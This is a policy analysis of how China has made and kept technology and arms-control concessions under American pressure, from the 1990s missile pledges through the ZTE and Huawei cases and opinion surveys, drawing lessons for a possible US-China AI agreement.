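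In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on ten Chinese organisations, and Beijing threatened to reconsider its promise to limit missile exports. For months it ignored an American offer to waive the sanctions in return for a firmer commitment. The sale of a supercomputer and an exemption for satellites brought Chinese negotiators back in January 1994, but they made little progress until June, when Clinton stopped tying China's trade status to human rights. Medeiros infers that Chinese leaders were willing to bargain over missiles once they no longer felt Washington was threatening their political system.

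In October 1994 the two governments signed a joint statement that the United States would lift its sanctions and that, "once" it had done so, China would not export the missiles. China also accepted that a missile's inherent capability would decide whether the ban covered it. Beijing had argued that the M-11 was exempt because its advertised range was 290 kilometres, but the missile could fly further with a lighter load.

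In their remarks at the signing, published in Christopher and Qian's *The US and China* (1994), the two ministers described this agreement differently. Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, said it went beyond the MTCR's requirements. Qian said China was reaffirming a commitment it had made in March 1992, after the United States had lifted its earlier sanctions. On his account, American sanctions had only caused delay, and China had given up nothing new. Washington signed the waiver on 1 November, according to the US Department of State's *Waiver of Missile Technology Proliferation Sanctions on Foreign Persons* (1994).

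Wolfsthal (1994) wrote in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that "history repeated itself", and the pattern continued. China stopped exporting complete missiles of the kind the agreement covered, but its companies sold components and production equipment instead, and reportedly helped Pakistan build a missile factory. In 1995 Chinese officials said that their promise to follow the MTCR's guidelines had never included its annex, which lists the controlled equipment.

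When Clinton visited China in June 1998, the two governments promised in a joint statement to prevent exports that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear weapons or missiles to deliver them. Late that year, however, Chinese companies increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme, according to an American official whom Medeiros interviewed. Beijing made a further promise in November 2000, this time in a statement by a foreign ministry spokesperson. China said it would not help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and would publish a list of items needing an export licence (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The statement did not mention the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), although it used the regime's range and payload limits. Less than an hour later, the State Department waived sanctions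 for past Chinese sales and resumed processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. It punished the Pakistani and Iranian buyers instead. Representative Christopher Cox complained in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow* that Beijing had given "virtually the same promise" in 1994 and then broken it.

By September 2001 Washington had imposed new sanctions on a Chinese company that it accused of supplying Pakistan's missile programme. Chinese officials denied the shipments and argued that the promise did not cover contracts signed before November 2000. In August 2002 Beijing finally published missile export regulations, with a control list much like the MTCR's. That same week Washington designated a Uyghur militant group as terrorist, as Beijing had wanted, which may or may not have been in return for the regulations. China applied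 to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members doubted its controls and did not admit it. The United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile programme in 2024.

### The nuclear treaties

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, after more than two decades of calling it discriminatory. Washington had encouraged this for years without threatening a particular penalty. Although Medeiros generally emphasises American influence, he concludes that this decision had little to do with specific US policies. Chinese officials had noticed that the superpowers were cutting their arsenals and that many developing countries had joined. Membership would require almost nothing new of China, which had already made most of the same promises, and it would help end the isolation that followed Tiananmen.

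China's compliance was imperfect at first. In late 1995 a subsidiary of the state nuclear company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are used in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. American law could have required the president to cancel $10 billion in loan guarantees for companies doing business in China, and Washington quietly stopped approving such loans for three months. On 11 May 1996 Beijing stated that "China does not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities", those closed to international inspectors, and presented this as existing policy. Chinese officials privately confirmed that the policy covered ring magnets, but the foreign ministry never formally admitted the sale.

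The test ban was a bigger sacrifice for China. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so banning tests by both countries preserved a large American advantage in data. China also had to drop its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. Many countries put pressure on China, mostly through diplomacy. Japan suspended grant aid over Chinese testing, but Washington imposed no sanctions.

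China received nothing obvious in return for signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When it announced a testing moratorium in July 1996, hours after its last declared test, it said it was responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. American officials have since accused it of testing secretly, which it denies. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

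The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a capability limit, because it restricted what China could develop for itself. Beijing accepted the same limit as the other nuclear powers while it was behind them, despite its old complaint that such limits protect the leader. However, China hurried through a last series of tests before signing, which weakens the precedent. By 1996 it may have had the same kind of essential data that Zhou Enlai accused the nuclear powers of having collected in 1963.

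### The Iran pledge of 1997

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed Iran, as a member, to trade in civilian nuclear technology. The United States nevertheless wanted China to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran because it believed that Tehran was secretly trying to build a bomb. Washington's main leverage in 1997 was the prospect of a successful state visit by President Jiang Zemin, the first by a Chinese leader since 1985. It also offered to put into effect a nuclear trade agreement that the two countries had signed in 1985.

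China agreed to cancel the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant to Iran, and to start no new nuclear projects there after finishing two small ones. It also promised to stop selling Iran certain anti-ship cruise missiles whose range was too short for the MTCR to cover. Qian gave the nuclear assurance to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in writing, and White House officials announced it.

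The trade agreement was worth little to China. Its nuclear industry already had reactors from several countries and bought none from the United States in the years that followed. Medeiros concludes that Jiang wanted the political benefits. The two governments declared that they were building "towards a constructive strategic partnership", and President Clinton privately assured Jiang that he did not support Taiwanese independence.

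The promises did Jiang some political harm. Chinese military officials told Medeiros that several people in the armed forces and defence industry had opposed them as empty concessions, and many there saw them as capitulation to American demands. Weeks argues that regime insiders like these are best placed to punish a leader. They did not stop Jiang, who was unusually secure that autumn and had more reason than most leaders to think he could withstand the criticism. Deng had died in February, Hong Kong had returned to China in July, and a party congress had just removed one of Jiang's main rivals.

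Medeiros reports that the CIA's twice-yearly reviews confirmed that China kept its nuclear promise on Iran up to 2001, the last year he covers. China kept it even after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and Beijing suspended arms control talks. Chinese missile assistance to Pakistan increased at about the same time. The Iran promise may have been easier to keep because Beijing had already halted one of the reactor sales by 1995.

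### When pressure backfired

In July 1993 the CIA received information that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Washington demanded that it turn back. Jiang privately assured the American ambassador that he had investigated and that the chemicals were not on board. The ambassador thought he was probably telling the truth, since a new president would hardly stake his credibility on such a small matter, but Washington did not back down. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which spent about three weeks stranded at sea. Beijing eventually let American, Chinese and Saudi inspectors examine the cargo in a Saudi port. They found no such chemicals, and the United States neither apologised nor paid compensation.

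Chinese television broadcast the final inspection nationwide. According to Medeiros, the affair introduced most Chinese people to non-proliferation and led them to associate it with American efforts to hold China back. Chinese officials who had privately believed the American information lost trust in Washington. The foreign ministry called the episode bullying, but state television has since celebrated it as a diplomatic triumph because the inspection proved China right.

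The case of the cargo ship Yinhe is likely to come up in any discussion of foreign inspection of Chinese data centres. Beijing accepted an inspection of the ship under heavy public pressure, which is evidence that it can accept one. But that inspection took place in a foreign port, and Beijing apparently knew that the inspectors would find nothing. A data centre in China might contain both commercial and military secrets, and Chinese officials could not be sure that inspectors would find nothing there.

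Incentives have failed too. In 1998 the Clinton administration offered to support China's membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and to let it launch more American satellites. Chinese officials replied that they were not ready to discuss it. Medeiros thinks Washington misread the problem by offering commercial benefits in return for limits on missile exports, which Beijing had come to connect with American arms sales to Taiwan.

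### The agreement on commercial hacking

In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing secrets from American companies. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, weeks before Xi was due in Washington on a state visit, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had benefited from hacking. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

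On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The commitment was mutual, but in practice it required much more of China, because the United States maintained that it spied for national security and did not pass stolen secrets to American companies. Xi avoided sanctions during his visit. He had already said publicly that the Chinese government did not engage in commercial theft, so he could present the agreement as a restatement of Chinese policy. China soon made similar commitments to Britain and the G20.

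In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that it had recorded 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected were based in China. The monthly number had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The agreement may have contributed to this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement was reached. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption. Some groups may have become harder to detect.

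The improvement may have been smaller than it appeared, and it did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was still stealing commercial secrets through hacking. That December the Justice Department charged two men with a long campaign of intrusions on behalf of Chinese state security, and American officials said China had broken its promise. Beijing denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the agreement, though hackers may well have resumed for other reasons.

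### TikTok

In 2020 the first Trump administration ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. Beijing responded by adding recommendation algorithms to the technologies that companies need permission to export, which gave it a veto over a sale. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok or see it banned. A deal seemed close in April 2025 but collapsed when Trump announced new tariffs and Beijing signalled that it would not approve the sale.

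American and Chinese negotiators agreed on a framework for TikTok's American business during trade talks in Madrid in September 2025. Under the deal, which closed in January 2026, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over American user data and the security of the algorithm. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture and all of its American advertising and online shopping businesses. It licensed the algorithm instead of selling it, which mattered politically because Beijing had insisted for five years that the technology was not for sale. Chinese officials described the arrangement as a commercial matter that companies would settle under Chinese law, with the government reviewing any technology export.

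Beijing gave way on who controlled TikTok's American business as part of wider talks that also brought tariff relief. It did not accept any limit on developing algorithms in China, so the case is better evidence of how Beijing presents concessions than of what it would accept on AI safety. It shows that Xi's government, like Jiang's, will accept an American demand if it can describe the result as a Chinese decision.

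### How Beijing presents a concession

Beijing has mostly accepted American demands in one of four forms, each of which could have a counterpart in AI.

| Form | Past example | What Beijing could tell its own public | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign decision | Nuclear test moratorium, 1996; missile statement, 2000 | China chose this for its own reasons | Beijing announces a ceiling on training runs |
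| Domestic regulation | Missile export rules, 2002 | China is enforcing its own law | Developers need a Chinese licence for very large training runs |
| Mutual statement | Missiles, 1994; hacking, 2015 | Both countries made commitments | A joint promise to keep humans in control |
| Commercial licence | TikTok, 2026 | Companies made a deal that China approved | A developer accepts outside testing in order to sell abroad |

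A company can also accept American terms on its own behalf, as ZTE did in 2018. In several of the government cases, a private letter or conversation supplied details that the public text left out. The ring magnet settlement probably used this approach best, since Washington got a specific assurance while Beijing publicly announced only a general principle.

The same flexibility made the agreements easy to break. Chinese officials could say that a promise covered missiles but not their components, or new contracts but not old ones. American officials made this worse by exaggerating what they had obtained. Baker told Congress in 1992 that China had specifically agreed to restrict the M-11, but later acknowledged that the promise probably did not cover it. Medeiros describes a cycle in which a vague Chinese assurance led to an overconfident American announcement and then to an accusation of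 cheating.

An AI agreement could easily lead to the same kind of dispute. If Beijing promised to avoid "dangerous" training runs and American officials announced a cap, the two governments would be arguing about compliance within months. A public statement with a confidential technical annex might work better, if both sides had agreed on the numbers.

Domestic regulation has an advantage over other forms of restraint because it makes someone in Beijing responsible for enforcing the promise. In September 1997, after American pressure, China published nuclear export rules with a control list identical to the one the main nuclear suppliers used. Medeiros found that China's nuclear exports became much easier to control afterwards, partly because the industry was small. Chinese missile exporters had been harder to restrain, partly because several were run by relatives of senior leaders.

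### American pressure or concern for reputation

One of two competing explanations for these cases comes from Medeiros, who argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in changing Chinese policy. The missile promises support this argument, since hardly anyone else was pressing China to make them and it usually got something in return. On this view, Washington should find things Beijing wants and trade them for limits on AI.

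In *Social States*, Johnston asks why China cooperated in security institutions between 1980 and 2000 even when doing so went against its material interests. He examines three ways participation can change a government's behaviour. Officials may copy other members because they are new and unsure how to act (mimicking), comply because they want approval and dislike being isolated (social influence), or come to believe that the rule is right (persuasion). The test ban fits social influence best, because China gave up something of military value and received little except approval.

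Neither explanation fits every case well. Concern for reputation did not stop China from helping Pakistan build missiles, and American pressure does not explain why it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two are hard to separate in the Iran case, because Washington mainly offered Jiang prestige. American pressure could get Beijing to make both nuclear and missile promises, but Medeiros gives Chinese beliefs a large role in whether it kept them. He finds that Beijing kept its nuclear promises better because Chinese officials had come to think that nuclear proliferation was bad for China, whereas few saw anything especially wrong with selling missiles.

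Those beliefs changed slowly, partly through contact with foreigners. In the 1980s and 1990s American scientists met Chinese weapons scientists regularly, and American foundations helped pay for China's first arms control research programmes. The specialists who emerged went on to advise the government and help write its export rules. AI safety researchers in the two countries already meet, and if the nuclear history is a guide, their meetings might do more for a lasting agreement than another round of sanctions, although that process took more than a decade in the nuclear case, which is a long time in AI.

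### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases show that Beijing sometimes gives way on technology under American pressure, but not how often. They are a handful of well-known episodes, and outsiders rarely learn of demands that Beijing rejected in private. Washington also tended to combine threats with rewards, so it is difficult to say which worked. The detailed history of the missile and Iran cases comes largely from one American scholar, although he interviewed many Chinese officials.

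Still, Beijing often made concessions when its leaders wanted better relations, particularly before or during a high-level visit, and it was more likely to go back on them after a quarrel over something else. The F-16 sale weakened the first missile promise, and a new chip rule might do the same to an AI agreement. A negotiator who wanted a cap on computing to last would need some assurance that the Commerce Department was not about to undermine it.

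AI also matters far more to China than what it gave up in these cases. Missile exports brought in foreign currency for struggling aerospace companies, but China's economic plans never depended on them. Party leaders expect AI to raise productivity across the economy and strengthen the armed forces. Apart from the test ban, the agreements restricted what China sold, stole or controlled abroad, not what it developed at home. This suggests Beijing would find it much easier to promise not to export a dangerous AI system than to promise not to build one.

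American threats are weaker than they were in the 1990s, when China badly wanted American satellites to launch, American computers and secure access to the American market. By 2002 Medeiros already thought that non-proliferation sanctions did China very little harm and that its leaders were increasingly dismissive of them. China can now also retaliate in kind. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and within weeks Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List.

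Greater strength could make Xi less willing to concede, because he has less need to. But it could also make a concession less embarrassing, since a powerful country can more plausibly say it chose to accept a limit. Jiang made his most controversial promises when he was politically strongest, and Xi is more secure than Jiang ever was.

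## What happened to ZTE and Huawei, and how it is remembered

Xi was already very secure in power in the spring of 2018, as China's legislature had abolished the two-term limit on his presidency in March. In May he asked Trump to save the Chinese company ZTE from American punishment. ZTE's acceptance of Washington's terms is still the clearest example of a Chinese organisation publicly submitting to the United States. Huawei refused to plead guilty to similar charges, lost far more business and became a national hero.

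### How Washington stopped ZTE

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, built networks in Iran with American parts, in violation of US sanctions, and shipped equipment to North Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The combined penalty was $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million. ZTE also accepted a seven-year ban on buying American goods that would take effect only if it broke the agreement.

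ZTE broke the agreement within months. It had told American officials that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. But nearly all of them had received their bonuses, and ZTE sent the promised letters of reprimand only after the Commerce Department asked for proof in February 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* describes this as part of a longer history of deception. In early 2016, for example, ZTE had formed a team to destroy records of its Iranian business and threatened its members with a 1 million yuan penalty if they talked. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid cutting some bonuses. The bureau answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks before, and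 activated the ban on 15 April.

Five days later ZTE (2018) called the penalty "unacceptable". It said it had reported the false statements itself and had spent more than $50 million on compliance in 2017. But it could not make its products without parts from American companies such as Qualcomm and Intel, and in early May it told investors that its main operations had stopped.

### Xi's appeal to Trump

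Beijing tried to get the ban lifted through the trade talks. Chinese officials raised it with an American delegation in Beijing (Euronews, 2018) and made saving ZTE one of their priorities (Fortune, 2018). Xi then raised it with Trump by telephone on 8 May. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, wrote in his memoir that Trump said he had told the Commerce Department to work something out. Xi replied that he would then owe Trump a favour, according to *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’* (Zheng).

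Bolton had fallen out with Trump by the time he published this, but other officials had already given similar accounts. Trump's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said in May 2018 that the president was responding to a request from Xi, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Kudlow Says US Has ‘Always Had A Security Concern’ On ZTE* (2018). Peter Navarro, a trade adviser, called the eventual settlement "a personal favor" to Xi, as FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal* reported.

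On 13 May Trump announced on Twitter that he and Xi were "working together" to get ZTE back into business, because China had lost too many jobs. *Too Many Jobs in China Lost* (Meyer 2018) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China "highly commends" the move. Xi evidently thought he could safely ask an American president for help, and there is no public sign that it weakened him. Trump's wording helped, because Chinese readers would have seen two presidents cooperating rather than Xi asking for a favour.

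### The terms of the settlement

Washington and ZTE signed a new agreement in June 2018. ZTE had to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, an account from which the US government could take the money if ZTE misbehaved during the next ten years. This came on top of the $892 million it had already paid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* also required ZTE to do the following:

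- Replace both companies' entire boards within 30 days, and dismiss every executive at or above the rank of senior vice president.
- Pay for a compliance coordinator whom the bureau would choose, with a staff of at least six, for ten years. The coordinator would have "full and complete access" to personnel, systems, facilities and technical information related to compliance.
- Let American officials check inside China how it used American goods. These checks would fall outside the understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries.
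- Clear any press release about the settlement with the American authorities, and never publicly deny the allegations.
- Hold two public symposia in China on how to comply with American export rules.

All fourteen ZTE directors resigned on 29 June, according to the company's notice, *董事辭職公告* (2018). Washington lifted the ban in July, 88 days after announcing it.

Earlier concessions, such as the missile promises of the 1990s, allowed Beijing to choose its own wording and keep details private. With ZTE, however, Washington published the agreement and controlled what the company could say about it. The humiliation was also personal for Zhang Zhenhui, an executive vice president who said he bore no responsibility for the violations. He called his dismissal "deeply humiliating" in a farewell letter that spread online, as Arab News' *Departing ZTE executive describes ‘deep humiliation’ in farewell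 letter* (2018) reported.

ZTE is a company, however, and the Chinese state did not sign the settlement. The settlement left Beijing some control over what the Americans could see, since ZTE could withhold state secrets from investigators if it described the documents and asked the government for permission to release them. Even so, ZTE's largest shareholder was a state-backed company, and Beijing let an American-appointed monitor work inside the firm. The settlement is therefore a more relevant precedent for inspecting Chinese AI developers than the search of the cargo ship Yinhe in a Saudi port.

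### Who Chinese commentators blamed

Official reactions in April 2018 were mostly defiant. The commerce ministry warned Washington not to be "too clever", and the editor of Global Times wrote on social media that "[We] are all ZTE people". But Quartz described a report, apparently from a research centre under the regulator of state-owned companies, that called ZTE's handling of the Americans "stupid and passive". Its author complained that other Chinese companies were suffering because of ZTE's "short-sightedness and dishonesty". The centre confirmed that the named author was affiliated with it but did not confirm that the document was authentic. The news portal Sina soon deleted its article about the report.

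State media could make part of the same criticism once a deal was in sight. On 26 May Xinhua wrote on the messaging app WeChat that the Americans had almost stripped ZTE alive, but its first lesson was that Chinese companies must not take chances, according to a summary in CCAS India's *CHINA-ECONOMY*. *Caution as 'trade terrorist' coming to town*, an opinion article for CGTN, the state broadcaster's English service, called the terms a "bitter pill" and told Chinese companies to honour their contracts. ZTE's chairman, Yin Yimin, apologised to its 80,000 employees and promised no more violations, according to Arab News' *ZTE chairman promises no more compliance violations, apologizes* (2018).

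In *“中兴事件”视角下美国贸易出口管制及风险防范*, an article on a Beijing city government website, Liu Junxia (2018) pointed out that the American investigation of ZTE began in 2012, long before the trade war, and that China had put great effort into negotiating relief. Liu advised companies going abroad to obey international rules and laws.

There were at least two lessons to draw from ZTE's case: China should stop depending on American parts, and companies should not lie to regulators. The first was also the theme of the newspaper series on chokepoint technologies that began that week, and it was more useful to a party that already wanted self-reliance.

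### What happened to Huawei

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, at Vancouver airport. American prosecutors wanted to try her for misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Meng fought extradition for nearly three years while on bail in Vancouver. In September 2021 she reached an agreement under which prosecutors deferred the charges and later dropped them. She admitted making false statements to the bank but did not plead guilty. China freed the two Canadians within hours and denied that it had exchanged them for her.

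State television broadcast Meng's arrival in Shenzhen live. She wore a red dress, and the crowd on the tarmac sang "Ode to the Motherland". A People's Daily commentary declared that no force could stop China's advance. Chinese coverage stressed that she had not pleaded guilty and said little about what she had admitted. ZTE had needed Washington's approval for press releases about its settlement, but Beijing was free to present Meng's deal as a victory.

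American restrictions on Huawei itself did much more damage. A year after the company went on the Entity List, the 2020 rule on foreign-made chips cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its most advanced processors. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021.

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without advance notice. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for the export controls, was visiting China at the time. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's main chip using a more advanced process than Washington had meant to allow. Chinese internet users circulated mock advertisements with Raimondo as Huawei's brand ambassador, and Global Times presented the phone as proof that American suppression had failed.

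Bloomberg reported that SMIC had used Dutch and American machines to make the phone's chip, which would mean that China had not produced it entirely on its own. Raimondo later said the chip was years behind American ones, which she took as evidence that the controls were working. Huawei did not say whether it had timed the release for her visit.

The legal case continued after the celebrations, and Huawei "bucked convention" by going to trial, according to Law360's *NY Huawei Case Roars To Life With Historic Corp. RICO Trial*. On 24 November 2026, five days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, a New York jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The verdict makes Huawei's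 behaviour look more like ZTE's than it does in the popular story, though Chinese nationalists may see it as more persecution.

### Whether holding out paid

Zhang Zhenhui contrasted the two companies in his farewell letter of July 2018, before Meng's arrest, and wrote that he hoped Huawei, as a Chinese company, could "straighten up its spine". In the version of the story that later became popular, ZTE is a warning against depending on Americans and obeying them, and Huawei shows that a company can resist and recover.

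Their sales point the other way.

| | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Response to American charges | Pleaded guilty in 2017, settled in 2018 | Went to trial, convicted in 2026 |
| American supplies | Restored after 88 days | Restricted since 2019 |
| Revenue before the worst restrictions took hold | 109 billion yuan (2017) | 891 billion yuan (2020) |
| Lowest revenue afterwards | 86 billion yuan (2018) | 637 billion yuan (2021) |
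| Revenue in 2024 | 121 billion yuan | 862 billion yuan |

ZTE passed its old level of sales by 2021, while Huawei was still slightly below its peak in 2024. This doesn't prove that Huawei should have settled, since Washington may never have offered it terms like ZTE's, and Huawei came out with chips and software that ZTE does not have. But the popular story combines dependence with compliance, when ZTE survived by complying after its dependence had nearly destroyed it. Huawei could hold out largely because it was less dependent to begin with, since it designed many of its own chips and had a far bigger research budget.

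Beijing was also less firm than the story implies. According to Bolton, Xi raised Huawei with Trump in June 2019 and again said that he would be indebted if Washington eased the sanctions. Xi apparently asked for this favour despite resenting past humiliations. When they met in Osaka that month, he lectured Trump on China's humiliation in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which gave German-held territory in China to Japan.

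Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has tried to restrain some of the enthusiasm. In May 2019 he told Chinese reporters that people should not equate buying Huawei's products with patriotism, and that members of his own family used iPhones. At a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, he told Xi that worries about China's lack of its own chips and operating systems had eased. But that June he said in the People's Daily that the United States had "exaggerated Huawei's achievements" and that Huawei's best chip was still a generation behind American ones.

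Public sympathy for Huawei has also had limits. In late 2019 Chinese internet users learned that police had held a former Huawei employee, Li Hongyuan, for 251 days after the company accused him of extortion in a dispute over severance pay. Prosecutors released him for lack of evidence. Many people compared his time in a cell with Meng's in a large Vancouver house, and censors deleted some of the criticism.

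### From asking for relief to retaliating

Beijing had few ways to respond to the ZTE ban in 2018, and none of them could replace the parts ZTE needed. It was already matching some of Trump's tariffs, and it could delay American business deals. Meyer mentions a Bloomberg report that Chinese regulators restarted a stalled review of Qualcomm's bid for another chipmaker, NXP, the day after Trump's tweet, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

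The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of pressure "weaponized interdependence", meaning that a government uses its control of a global network to coerce others. Good Authority applies the term to the ZTE ban. Over the next few years China built the means to do the same:

- **May 2019:** Days after Washington listed Huawei, Xi visits a factory that makes rare-earth magnets. Many observers take this as a threat, but no restrictions follow. On 31 May the commerce ministry announces a list of "unreliable" foreign entities, China's answer to the Entity List.
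- **December 2020 and June 2021:** An export control law and then a law against foreign sanctions take effect.
- **August 2023:** Exporters begin to need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.
- **April 2025:** Two days after Trump announces worldwide tariffs, China requires licences for seven rare earths.
- **October 2025:** China extends the controls to foreign products with even a trace of Chinese rare earths, as Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, describes. It suspends the new rules weeks later in a truce.
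- **June 2026:** China restricts exports to ten American companies in reply to a Pentagon blacklist, a response that Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, reports. It also limits government purchases from 46 American firms, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*.

China's October 2025 rule closely copied the American rule that had cut Huawei off from TSMC, even though Chinese officials had called that rule long-arm jurisdiction. Each government claimed authority over goods made abroad with its country's materials or technology.

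The best evidence that the cases changed policy is that the commerce ministry announced its unreliable entity list about two weeks after Washington listed Huawei. Xi's instruction in April 2020 to make foreign supply chains more dependent on China is also consistent with such a change, though he gave it in a speech about the lessons of the pandemic. The ZTE ban probably sped up the search for domestic technology more than it started it, since the government had already set a goal in 2015 of making 70 percent of core components at home by 2025. The newsletter Sinocism predicted in April 2018 that China would redouble its efforts to remove American technology from its core computer systems.

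Other changes could also explain the retaliation. By 2025 China had a licensing system that could stop particular shipments, and Trump was threatening all of China's exports rather than one company that had lied to regulators. A government that had forgotten ZTE might have done the same if it knew how many American factories needed Chinese magnets. Retaliation also brought results, which gave Beijing a good reason to repeat it.

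The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that followed the 2025 truce, so Beijing's ability to retaliate did not make it less willing to talk. That ability may even make a concession easier to defend, since Xi no longer has to rely on an American president's goodwill.

### What the cases imply for AI

American officials punished ZTE and Huawei under American law for past conduct. An AI agreement would set rules for future conduct, presumably binding American developers too. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods has almost nothing in common with ZTE's settlement, so an official who cited ZTE to reject either would probably have another objection.

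The ZTE settlement does show Chinese officials what foreign inspection can involve. They could conclude that inspectors who arrive to check one thing will stay for ten years and get executives dismissed, or that a partly state-owned company can let American monitors in and still prosper. The facts support both lessons and don't determine which one Xi would choose. It would be more informative to know whether Chinese negotiators have cited ZTE in private when rejecting a particular term.

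The comparison with ZTE would be obvious if Washington alone chose the inspectors and could punish a Chinese developer at its own discretion. Joint inspections would weaken the comparison, especially if neither government could impose penalties by itself.

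## What surveys, experiments and censorship data show about online nationalism

The online posts mocking an American commerce secretary after Huawei's comeback do not show how many people would think worse of Xi for signing an AI agreement. Survey experiments come closer to measuring this. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, for example one in which China stands firm and one in which it yields, and then ask everyone how well the government did. Because the groups are random, any large difference in their answers probably comes from the story. The most relevant experiments concern military threats, tariffs and trade in technology, and none covers an AI agreement.

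### Threatening and then retreating

In a 2018 preprint, Li and Chen describe three online surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults, run in 2014 and 2015. People in the first two surveys read that one country had invaded another. In one version China stayed out, and in others it threatened to intervene but then backed down. Disapproval of the government was 12 percentage points higher after an empty verbal threat than when China stayed out. The same experiment in the United States had produced a 16-point difference. The Chinese difference was 14 points in the second survey but only 5.6 in the first, small enough that it could have been due to chance.

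Disapproval generally didn't rise more when China went further before retreating. It rose by 7.5 points if China had first moved its forces, by 6.8 if it had used them without losing anyone, and by 13 if Chinese soldiers had died. In the American study, the increase grew steadily with each step, reaching 32 points. Li and Chen suspect that Chinese respondents gave the government some credit for showing strength, which would leave Beijing more room to retreat than a democratic government has.

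Their third survey asked 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval rose by about 7 points if China promised troops and sent none, and by 10 if it sent them and withdrew them halfway through. When people who disapproved explained why, 62 percent mentioned China's reputation. The same concern could help an AI agreement last, because some Chinese citizens would presumably dislike seeing their government break it. A confidential annex would not benefit, because the public would not know about it.

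Weiss and Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) reports two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Beijing may therefore gain a little at home from tough talk as long as it avoids saying what it will do.

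Tough talk about what foreigners have done is riskier. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, which relies on a real event instead of random assignment. They argue that leaders who cite a foreign provocation, even an exaggerated one, face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. The foreign ministry's attack on the November 2026 chip rule could have been harmless bluster, or it could have raised expectations that Xi disappointed two days later in Shenzhen.

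### Giving in to American tariffs

In *Harnessing the Masses*, a Yale dissertation, Yue (2021) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a concession under American economic pressure. During the trade war, Yue surveyed 2,110 Chinese internet users in August 2018 and 1,398 in January 2019, including about a thousand from the first round. Each person read about a possible outcome of the talks with Washington and rated the government's handling of it on a five-point scale.

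In August, approval was about half a point higher if China refused American demands throughout than if it conceded at once. Publicly vowing to stand firm before conceding at the negotiating table made no clear difference. Approval was lowest if China held out, suffered the tariffs and then gave in, at 0.63 points below what it was if China refused throughout.

By January, after the tariffs had been in force for several months, that gap had narrowed to 0.40. Respondents still cared about China's reputation for toughness, but they had become more worried about the economy. In August, economic losses mattered less than a fifth as much as reputation in explaining their approval, and by January they mattered about half as much. Among the half of the sample less hostile to the United States, the two concerns roughly cancelled out, so they approved of conceding and refusing about equally. *External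 coercion and public support* (Yue 2025), a shorter version of the study, reaches similar conclusions.

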